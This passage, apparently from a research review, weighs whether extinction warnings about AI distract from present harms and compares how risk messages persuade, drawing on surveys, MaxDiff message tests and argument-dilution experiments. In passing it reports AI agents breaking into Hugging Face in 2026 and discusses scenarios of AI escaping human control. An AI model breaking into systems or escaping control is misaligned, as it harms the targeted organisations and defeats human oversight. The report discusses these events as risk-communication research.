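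| Capability to cause existential risks | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
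| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made readers think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven figures for immediate risks are positive, whereas most would be negative if the headlines had also distracted people from those risks. Only one of the six remains significant after the adjustment, however, so there is also no firm evidence that warnings about extinction *increase* concern about present harms.

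The exception is Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated immediate risks 0.42 points less significant if they occurred. This fits the distraction hypothesis, and it is plausible because misinformation can seem minor compared with human extinction. However, the adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Study 3, which had more participants, found a small rise instead. Study 3's coefficient and P value imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a slight fall but not with one as large as in Study 2.

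The Study 2 result was probably due to chance, since that study alone tested 27 hypotheses. Still, the two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce, and the studies differed in two ways. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, but everyone in Study 3 was American, so the replication would have missed any difference in how British readers reacted. Participants also rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind in Study 2 and all of the statements in Study 3.

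Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Gilardi repeats this in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a University of Zurich press release about the study. The ratings support only the narrower claim that people thought immediate risks more *likely*, as would be expected for harms that are already happening. People rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally. Taken literally, this would mean that they see a catastrophe for humanity as no more significant than biased software. Perhaps participants don't treat such a scale as a measure of size, in which case it is an imprecise way to find out whether bias has come to look small.

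### What five headlines can't show

Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on measures of capability, likelihood and impact. None of these captures salience, which critics fear present harms will lose. The studies also included rankings of AI's possible outcomes and a petition for responsible AI development, which come closer to measuring salience and action.

Participants saw five headlines once and then answered questions. The distraction that critics describe would build up over months of coverage, so a study with a single exposure could easily miss it. The experiment also removed most of the competition for attention. Reading about extinction did not take the place of reading about bias, because the control group read no story about bias either. When a newspaper has room for only one AI story, running one about extinction means leaving out one about deepfakes. Comparing the existential-risk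 group with the immediate-risk group would come closer to this situation, since each group read one kind of story in place of the other.

No group in the experiments read both kinds of headline, so the results don't show how a combined message affects either concern. The experiments also tested only whether warnings about future AI reduce concern about present harms, not whether headlines about bias make extinction seem less likely.

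Participants did not rate how much they trusted the source, and all the headlines had the same newspaper style. A reader who took an extinction warning for a sales pitch might also discount the next warning about AI, including one about discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their Prolific volunteers for ideology and gender, but the volunteers are not a random sample of either country. The last fieldwork also took place two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A headline about AI escaping control was speculative in 2024, but one about an agent that has already attacked a company reports a present harm and may compete with stories about deepfakes more directly than extinction warnings did.

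Emma Hoes said in the University of Zurich release that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The data support this limited claim for individual readers.

### Funders, journalists and legislators

In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) leave open whether existential warnings distract institutions from present harms. In their view, Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against such distraction in individuals, but the warnings could still affect agendas, funding, expertise and what regulators attend to.

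*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs the institutional argument that talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI causes today. According to this argument, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not yet exist. Seven philosophers wrote the paper, one of them from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. They ask whether each effect occurred, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

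Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. The philosophers' simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's release attracted the money and the rush of investment then caused the alarm. More money could also pay for work on both kinds of risk. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they have been in other industries too, and those in tobacco and energy mostly played down the dangers. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

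The paper is less convincing about companies. In its main example, Google's chief executive called biased output from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows that a company responds to a scandal, but it is weak evidence of what its lobbyists prefer to discuss.

The philosophers judge the distraction argument largely unsupported, and nobody has produced good evidence for it. But most of their counterexamples show that present harms received some attention, while the hypothesis is that they received less than they otherwise would have. Their point that Google searches related to AI ethics grew or held steady has the same problem, because interest in AI as a whole was soaring and a steady number of searches could have been a shrinking share. They also accept that Britain's AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, which they attribute to international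 meetings naturally taking up global problems. That is a fair explanation, though a critic could reply that a government that chooses to host such a meeting has already decided where to direct its effort.

Counts of what institutions discuss show no sign that existential risk dominates the discussion. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the harms in 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6% of the articles. Legal and rights-related risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy, appeared in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.24%. The labels are rough, because the model put about 15% of the harms in a test sample into a plainly wrong category. The totals also pool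 nearly three years of news, so extinction stories could have crowded out others for several weeks in the spring of 2023 without noticeably changing the totals. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of opinion pieces in Sweden, also found little about long-term risk.

American state legislatures seem even less preoccupied with rogue AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) analysed reports from the 18 state AI committees that had published one, nearly all since 2023. Discrimination or toxic content came up in 61% of the reports and misinformation in 44%. None discussed AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human ones, a subject that appears in 48% of the research documents behind the AI risk repository. The committees did, however, discuss AI's benefits in more depth than its risks across the sectors they covered.

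Leach (2026) makes a similar observation about Washington in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a study of six hearings on AI, with 15 hours of testimony, that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach argues that promises of future benefits drew attention away from present harms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the senators that AI might one day help to cure cancer and deal with climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. Senators then repeated these hopes without the qualification. Even Stuart Russell, a prominent voice on AI's dangers who had signed the pause letter, contributed by estimating that machines with general human-level abilities could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

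This is one scholar's interpretation of one subcommittee, and Leach did not measure how much time the subcommittee spent on each subject. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so present harms were on the agenda. Still, the study offers an explanation that the distraction hypothesis leaves out. If legislators neglect biased software, the reason may be hope for benefits such as cures for cancer rather than fear of extinction.

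None of these studies compares the same institution before and after existential warnings became prominent, which is the comparison needed to test the institutional version of the hypothesis. For the press, researchers could track the weekly number of stories about bias, deepfakes and other tool harms, and their share of AI coverage, around the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. If the number kept to its earlier trend while the share fell, extinction stories had added to AI coverage without replacing stories about tool harms. If the number dropped below the trend, especially in the newspapers that gave the warnings the most space, that would support the hypothesis. Researchers could run the same test around the break-in of July 2026, an event whose date campaigners did not choose.

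Grant records could show whether funders moved money from present harms to extinction research, provided the records include rejected applications and the origin of the funds. The origin matters because a donor who is new to AI can fund extinction research without reducing funding for work on present harms. Researchers could also run an experiment with legislators. They could send every office a briefing on present harms, send a randomly chosen half a second briefing on existential risk, and record how many offices in each group follow up on the first. Fewer follow-ups from the offices that received both briefings would be direct evidence of distraction.

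## How present-harm and extinction messages perform on their own

Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction can change what people believe about AI. Campaigners usually also want people to sign petitions and press their representatives, and some have concluded that extinction is the wrong subject for motivating them to do so. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by comparing messages against each other. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk came last.

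### Eighteen messages in competition

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people across the United States to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling.

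Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Like the forced-choice polls, it prevents people from rating everything highly. The simplest score for a message is the number of times people chose it as most compelling minus the number of times they chose it as least compelling. In this invented example, 100 people each answer one question about the same four messages.

| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
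|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −40 |

In the real test, messages about jobs had the highest average score. The three messages about children also scored well and had the most consistent results of any theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a page by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the three organisations behind the study, reports the same result.

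Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. These results are less uniform than the claim, made on the page and in the paper's abstract, that it did worst "across all demographics". The performance of other themes also varied by audience. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs. Messages about inequality did best with people aged 25 to 34, and those about mental health with people aged 35 to 44. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

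Two present harms beat every other theme, but two others, inequality and mental health, scored poorly and did not do much better than extinction. Weapons of mass destruction, which could kill enormous numbers of people, scored better than inequality or mental health. The ranking therefore doesn't divide neatly between present harms and future catastrophes, and "present harms beat extinction" is too broad a summary.

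Three messages per theme are also too few to separate a theme from its wording. One mental health message, a very short story that read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme. Without it, the average for mental health was zero, meaning people chose the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the theme matters more than how a message presents it. That may be right for jobs and children, which did well in every version. For existential risk, three other messages might have scored differently, and the researchers call for more testing.

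### Compelling messages and changed minds

MaxDiff scores are relative, so a theme can come last and still persuade most of the people who hear it. Because every question produces one "most" and one "least", the scores in the table add up to zero, whether all four messages are excellent or all four are useless. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 62 people in 100 to sign a petition, and one about extinction would persuade 60. If everybody noticed the slight difference and ranked extinction last, its score would be −100.

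The study also had no control group and did not measure respondents' beliefs before and after reading. Respondents judged which message was compelling but were not asked to sign anything. In separate focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. If that is typical, the highest-scoring theme could produce less action than its score suggests.

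Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for groups of the public that could be mobilised on AI. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All of them want governments to reduce catastrophic risk, and they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. But they had a campaign strategy to support, which is a reason for an independent team to repeat the test.

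Another survey suggests that the message people find most compelling may not be the one that changes their minds. For AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest with 500 people. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

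One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. The survey introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only a claim that AI might contribute substantially to the production of music. It ranked third worst at raising people's estimates but third best for how compelling it seemed. Across all the arguments, the two measures were only loosely related. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. In MaxDiff, people compare messages rather than rate them, so it may do better, but it relies on the same kind of judgement.

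In the largest round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate started at 24% (the median was 11%) and rose by about 1.3%, apparently meaning percentage points. If about 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, chance alone could nearly explain the difference. Participants who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice, and those who chose between ranges gave lower estimates from the start.

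In the first round, when each argument came with a list of counterarguments, 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall in later rounds. The comparison is between successive polls, not randomly assigned groups, and the first poll was very small. Still, a split of 21 to 7 is hard to attribute to chance, and it is a problem for anyone who hopes to persuade people by presenting both sides fairly.

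The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools or change happening too fast. Arguments about new agents with bad goals ranked lower. This resembles the polls in which more people worried about humans using AI than about AI acting alone, although every argument here led to the same terrible outcome. However, with 500 participants and eleven arguments, each argument would have had only about 45 readers, so the order could easily change if the study were repeated.

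The appeal to expert opinion, in which experts gave extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", did worst. A commenter on the post pointed out that a reader who had just answered 24% might reasonably lower their estimate after seeing that figure. The argument might work better on people who start near zero.

### An hour with the argument at Harvard

Trippenbach and colleagues cite "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as a message so stark that most people will probably dismiss it. The phrase is the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares presented the book to about 180 people at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes using counterarguments he had collected in advance, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

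For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and could match both sets of answers for 89 people. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

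How much people's views changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject. The table excludes the one person who had heard nothing about it.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

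The groups began with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with everyone else. Perhaps the argument was new to them and the others had already taken it into account. The fall among the self-described experts comes from two people and could be due to chance. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their estimates, 0.8 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.3 for the whole group. That is a fairly large increase for one hour, given that specialists disagree on the question.

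This was an unusual audience. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median estimate before the talk was 50%. AI researchers gave 5% when a 2023 survey asked them a similar question, though that question did not assume that companies would carry on unimpeded. The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to report more worry after an hour on the subject. One of the two authors had also given the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge self-selection and social pressure, and say nobody knows whether the result would hold with other speakers or audiences.

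The event does show that a stark message about extinction need not repel people, at least when they have chosen to hear it. It also complicates the result about counterarguments, because Kestin raised them at Harvard and estimates still went up. One likely reason is that Soares was there to answer them, whereas the first AI Impacts poll presented the counterarguments last. The same commenter on that poll proposed following each counterargument with a response. A communicator who wants to be fair to the other side could therefore include its objections and reply to them, though no one has compared answered and unanswered counterarguments in a single experiment.

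### Why people resist the idea

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. First, people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, so they play down or reject the message. Second, people underestimate exponential growth. Forecasts of runaway AI often depend on systems that improve themselves at an increasing rate, so they feel unrealistic to people who expect steady progress. Third, people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which is called the self-reference effect. It is harder to relate to an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through, than to worries about a job or a child, which most people have had.

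The message test did not examine any of these theories. It measured which messages people preferred, not why, and the researchers say they inferred the link to the theories. Some of their results fit the theories poorly. If reminders of death drive people away, weapons of mass destruction should have been a weak theme too, but it wasn't. The researchers also point to a surge of Google searches about AI and suicide after the deaths of two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, as a sign of how strongly the public reacts to such stories. A defender could reply that the theory concerns a person's own death, not someone else's. Personal reference does not easily explain why the oldest respondents were among the keenest on messages about jobs, since many of them must have retired.

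They discuss one historical counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They answer that its audience knew the pictures of Hiroshima and, in many cases, remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is a good answer, but it gives up most of the explanation based on death, because it implies that people can face the possible end of everything if they have seen something like it on a smaller scale.

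A simpler explanation is that people find extinction improbable. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Participants thought preventing human extinction was a priority for society and deserved far more resources, which people who can't bear to think about extinction would be unlikely to say. But the median American put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%. Someone who holds both views might well pick a message about jobs over one about extinction without any psychological defence.

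Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023) examines objections to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence extinction statement, which named AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Of 1,101 Americans recruited online, 342 disagreed with the statement, and the researchers sorted their reasons into themes. A response could contain more than one theme.

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
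|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason may partly be a reaction to the sentence's wording, since many people objected to the comparison with other dangers rather than to the concern about AI. "It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the sentence doesn't mention. Younger respondents gave this reason more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%). Rethink Priorities suggests that naming other great dangers could provoke a backlash, but adds that people who reject the comparison may still think AI is a serious problem.

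Some of those who ruled out extinction were still worried about harm from AI tools. One feared governments using AI on their own people, and another called it "a tool that can be used for harm". A survey that recorded only "disagree" would not have distinguished them from people who dismissed AI risk altogether.

People gave these answers in roughly the first six months after GPT-4's release, and some are now out of date. One person argued that AI could not be close to causing extinction because Apple's Siri could not transcribe a text message correctly. Several were sure that a machine does only what its programmers tell it to. Other objections depend less on the state of the technology. Wilson reports that attempts to persuade people with a general awareness of AI often met the objection that every new technology brings predictions of catastrophe that never come true.

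Stated reasons are limited evidence, because people may not know why they hold a view and may invent a reason when asked. People who disagreed because the thought of death upset them probably wouldn't write that, so these answers can't rule out avoidance. They do show that many people have objections a communicator could answer, such as the belief that a danger deserves no preparation until it arrives.

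*The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on support for science funding, shows how researchers could test the idea of personal reference properly. It randomly divided American adults into three groups. The first spent about six minutes writing, with an AI's help, a personal account of waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to research training. The second read a ready-made story about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment. The third also wrote with the AI, but about something unrelated to policy. The researchers then measured how close the issue felt and how far people supported science funding. This design separates the effect of a personal connection from the effects of a moving story and of writing with a chatbot. It would also suit a warning about AI, with participants writing about loss of control instead of a long wait for a specialist.

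Personal reference may also depend on how someone tells the story. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post about an experiment with stories, recommends vivid accounts of the risk, particularly ones that give it a human face. It suggests describing AI systems that earn money, rent more computers and grow into a "population" of billions. If that works, many extinction messages are abstract because of how they are written, not because of their subject. But the therapist message failed even though it was vivid and written in the first person, so a human voice is not enough by itself.

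### A randomised trial of willingness to act

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, ran a randomised, preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults. It measured how willing people were to act on different AI harms after reading about them. The results appear in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a technology founder who wants campaigners to stop leading with extinction. On the trial's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

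This is better evidence about mobilisation than a ranking of messages, because it measures people's response to a harm they have just read about. The results are similar to the American test's at the bottom of the list, despite the different country and method, but differ more at the top. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but scored far below environmental harms in Britain. Many people name job loss among their main worries about AI, so the British result suggests that the most common worry is not necessarily the one that moves people to act.

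The size of the gap is harder to interpret. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab set its best-performing harm at 100 and measured the others against it. In that case, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that only 14% of readers were willing to act, or that extinction had a seventh of the effect on behaviour. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study, which is a measure of action and not just intention. But that figure combines all participants, so it does not show whether people who had read about extinction were more or less likely to sign than people who had read about something else.

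The post finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. These numbers are hard to compare because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march. The causes also differ, since the post says that opponents of data centres are protesting about water, electricity bills and noise, not about AI in the abstract. Their success is good evidence that people will act against a nearby project that costs them money, but not that they would support safety tests for the systems running inside it.

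## When a second argument strengthens a message and when it weakens it

Tests of single messages can help campaigners choose a subject, but they don't show what happens when the same audience hears about two. Suppose a speaker who wants safety rules for AI has a strong case about biased hiring software and is deciding whether to add a warning about agents that escape human control. The warning could strengthen or weaken the message, depending on how the audience combines the two arguments.

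If people *add* arguments, they judge each one separately and sum the results, so any argument with some merit increases their support. If they *average* arguments, they form one overall impression, and a weak argument lowers it. *The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) explains that both ideas come mostly from research on how people judge other people and bundles of products. A person's traits obviously belong together, so it is unsurprising that people average them. It was less clear whether people treat the arguments in a speech as parts of a whole.

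### How the averaging rule works

The psychologist Norman Anderson expressed averaging as a formula:

judgement = (w₀·s₀ + Σ wᵢ·sᵢ) / (w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

Here s₀ is the person's initial attitude, sᵢ is the strength of argument i on the same scale, and the w's are weights that set how much each item counts. The symbol Σ means a sum over all the arguments. In the following invented example, a person's support for AI safety rules starts at 5 out of 10 and all the weights are equal.

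| Arguments heard | Calculation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| One of strength 8 | (5 + 8) / 2 | 6.5 |
| One of strength 8 and one of strength 4 | (5 + 8 + 4) / 3 | 5.67 |
| One of strength 8 and one of strength 7 | (5 + 8 + 7) / 3 | 6.67 |

The argument of strength 7 raises support even though it is weaker than the first. Under this rule, a further argument raises support only if it is stronger than the person's current judgement, here 6.5. An argument of strength 6 would therefore raise support from 5 to 5.5 on its own, but lower it from 6.5 to 6.33 if it came after the strong argument.

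Support also depends on the weights. If the strong argument counts three times as much as anything else, adding the argument of strength 4 leaves support at 6.6 instead of 5.67. An argument that the listener ignores has a weight of zero, so it doesn't lower support.

### One strong argument among weaker ones

Obermaier and Koch ran four online experiments in German to find out which pattern applies to persuasive messages. Participants read an invented post or news article in favour of a project, then rated the project on a five-point scale. Some read one strong argument, and others read the same argument after three or four weaker ones. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two groups' ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary.

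| Study and subject | People analysed | Strong argument alone | With weaker arguments | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: renovating a cultural centre | 153 | 3.88 | 4.22 | +0.45 |
| 1b: rebuilding a railway line | 172 | 3.75 | 3.47 | −0.33 |
| 2: renovating a swimming pool | 118 | 4.32 | 4.04 | −0.39 |
| 3: a health check, weak support | 123 in the whole study | 3.56 | 3.11 | −0.45 |
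| 3: a health check, moderate support | 123 in the whole study | 3.56 | 4.07 | +0.54 |

In Study 1a, the strong argument was that new heating and insulation would cut energy use and air pollution. The weaker ones were about an extra window, softer lighting in the foyer and new terrace tiles. Adding the weaker arguments to the strong one increased support. Support was lowest, at 3.49, among people who read only the weaker arguments.

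Study 1b had the same design but the opposite result. A politician argued that a new railway line would save passengers 30 minutes, and some participants also read that the ride would be quieter, with fewer curves and less vibration. Adding these minor comforts reduced support. People who read only about the comforts scored just 2.70. Obermaier and Koch report a large overall effect (a partial η² of 0.21, meaning that the message accounted for about 21% of the variation in attitudes). However, most of it comes from the group that read only weak arguments, not from the difference between reading the strong argument alone and reading it with weak ones.

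They suspected that the weaker arguments in Study 1a were not weak enough. Participants had rated those arguments between 3.13 and 3.33 out of 5, whereas the railway arguments ranged from 2.49 to 3.20. For Study 2, they asked 30 students to rate 16 arguments for renovating a swimming pool and used the four weakest, such as removing scratches from the shower tiles, which scored between 2.13 and 2.43. Support fell again.

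Study 3 tested the explanation directly, with 123 young adults and an advertisement for an annual health check at a private hospital. Everyone read that the check could detect heart disease early. One group also read three moderate arguments, about diet tips, emotional stress and savings for the health system, which students had rated between 3.16 and 3.47. Another group also read three weak ones, including a free video about cholesterol and a chance to get out of the daily routine, which students had rated below 2. Compared with the early-detection claim alone, adding the moderate arguments increased support, while adding the weak ones reduced it. The version people read accounted for about 14% of the variation in their attitudes.

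The evidence that weak arguments do damage is less solid than four experiments might suggest. Obermaier and Koch used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. This is defensible for Studies 2 and 3, where they had predicted a fall, but not for Study 1b, since Study 1a had just found a rise. The means they report imply a two-sided P value of about 0.08 for Study 1b, which is not significant, and about 0.04 for Studies 2 and 3. The groups were also small, with 36 to 62 people each.

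Study 1a is also hard to reconcile with Anderson's rule. With equal weights, the rule can produce that study's three averages only if readers began with an attitude below the bottom of the scale. So people may have added the arguments, unless chance exaggerated the rise. Study 3 may still fit the rule. Its arguments, rated at about 3.3, raised an average attitude of 3.56, but strength and attitude were rated on different scales, and a middling argument for a health check might still justify a very favourable view of it. The rule helps explain why there is a threshold, but a communicator can't locate the threshold by comparing ratings of strength and attitude. Testing the whole message with and without the extra argument is safer.

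### Serious side effects among minor ones

Larger experiments on averaging come from drug advertising. American rules require advertisements for prescription drugs to mention side effects, and the lists often range from suicidal thoughts to dry mouth. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, tested whether the minor side effects make the whole list seem less serious. If people added up the severity of the side effects instead of averaging it, a longer list could only make the drug seem worse.

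They randomly assigned Americans to see or hear either the serious side effects alone or the serious and minor ones together. Participants then rated the severity of the side effects from 1 to 7. The effect size is again in standard deviations.

| Drug and format | People | Serious only | Serious and minor | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio advertisement | 804 | 5.62 | 5.43 | 0.17 |
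| Lunesta, print advertisement | 400 | 4.41 | 4.09 | 0.25 |
| Abilify, fact box | 399 | 5.74 | 5.33 | 0.37 |
| Concerta, advertisement text | 452 | 5.47 | 5.13 | 0.30 |
| Xylopinol, an invented sleeping drug | 400 | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.33 |

In every case the longer list made the drug seem less dangerous. Pooling these results with one further experiment gave an average effect of 0.285, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.37. This is a small effect, but in the Cymbalta test it came from only three seconds of a 78-second advertisement. Inattention probably doesn't explain the Cymbalta result, because people who heard the longer version remembered more of the serious side effects (3.18 against 2.78).

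In the Xylopinol experiment, another 204 people saw the full list with the serious side effects in large red type. They rated the severity at 5.84, almost exactly the same as people who saw only the serious ones. This supports averaging, since the red type presumably gave the serious items more weight. It also counts against the idea that a long list simply reassures people that the company is hiding nothing, because the list was just as long.

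The evidence that listing minor side effects also made the drugs more attractive is weaker. Sivanathan and Kakkar found no direct effect on attractiveness in the Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol experiments. They report an indirect effect, in which people who thought the side effects were less severe also found the drug more attractive. So a longer list can change how severe a danger seems without measurably changing how attractive people find the product.

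Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The nearest independent test came out online shortly before their paper. In *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure*, Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues (2018) showed television advertisements to 500 people with depression, 500 with insomnia and 500 with high cholesterol. Some advertisements listed all the risks, and others listed only the serious risks and those that patients could act on. The shorter lists cut the number of risks from 17 to 8 for depression, 11 to 6 for insomnia and 6 to 4 for cholesterol, according to Mezher (2017) in *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info*.

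The shorter list made the risks seem more severe only in the depression group, where the cut was largest, and a change in wording could also have caused that result. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, points out in its *Comments on Knowledge Ecology International’s August 3, 2020, Citizen Petition* (2020) that the shorter version for depression began by warning of "severe, life-threatening reactions", while the full version had a milder opening. The insomnia advertisement was for Lunesta, one of the drugs that Sivanathan and Kakkar had used, and shortening its list had no significant effect on perceived severity. With about 250 people seeing each list, however, the study could have missed an effect as small as theirs. On balance, the study offers little support for dilution and no strong evidence against it.

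*Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which people who knew the overall chance of a risk judged it less likely if they also saw the separate routes to it, each with its own small probability. In one example, a flea bite carries a 58% chance of infection, but the risk seems smaller after a breakdown such as 10% from one kind of flea and 8% from another. A speaker who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and then divides it among five scenarios might likewise make it seem less likely.

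### Applying the rule to warnings about AI

A claim about autonomous agents could weaken a case about present harms if the audience finds the claim implausible. A listener might accept that hiring software discriminates and support an audit law, then hear that AI could escape human control and start to think the whole case is exaggerated. Some people would very probably react this way, since people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement often did so because they didn't believe it.

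But a warning about autonomous agents can describe harms short of extinction. Someone who dismisses the risk of extinction may readily accept that an agent broke into a company, and in focus groups described in the next section, a real case made the claim about agents more plausible. The speaker can therefore choose a less extreme warning instead of leaving agents out.

Dilution could also work in the other direction, with minor harms making a catastrophic risk seem smaller. The drug experiments are the closest parallel, because participants judged the severity of a single thing from a list that mixed serious and minor items. A warning about losing control of advanced AI might seem less grave if the same paragraph mentioned that chatbots write clumsy poetry. But most of the present harms that campaigners raise, such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, are far more serious than dry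 mouth, and deepfakes worry more people than extinction does.

Which claim is weaker also depends on the question the audience is answering. When people judge how bad AI could get, mentioning a biased hiring tool may lower the average because its effects are much smaller than those of a catastrophe. When they decide whether to support regulation this year, the hiring tool may be the stronger argument because it is already doing harm. A combined message might therefore make AI seem less dangerous but still win more support for regulation.

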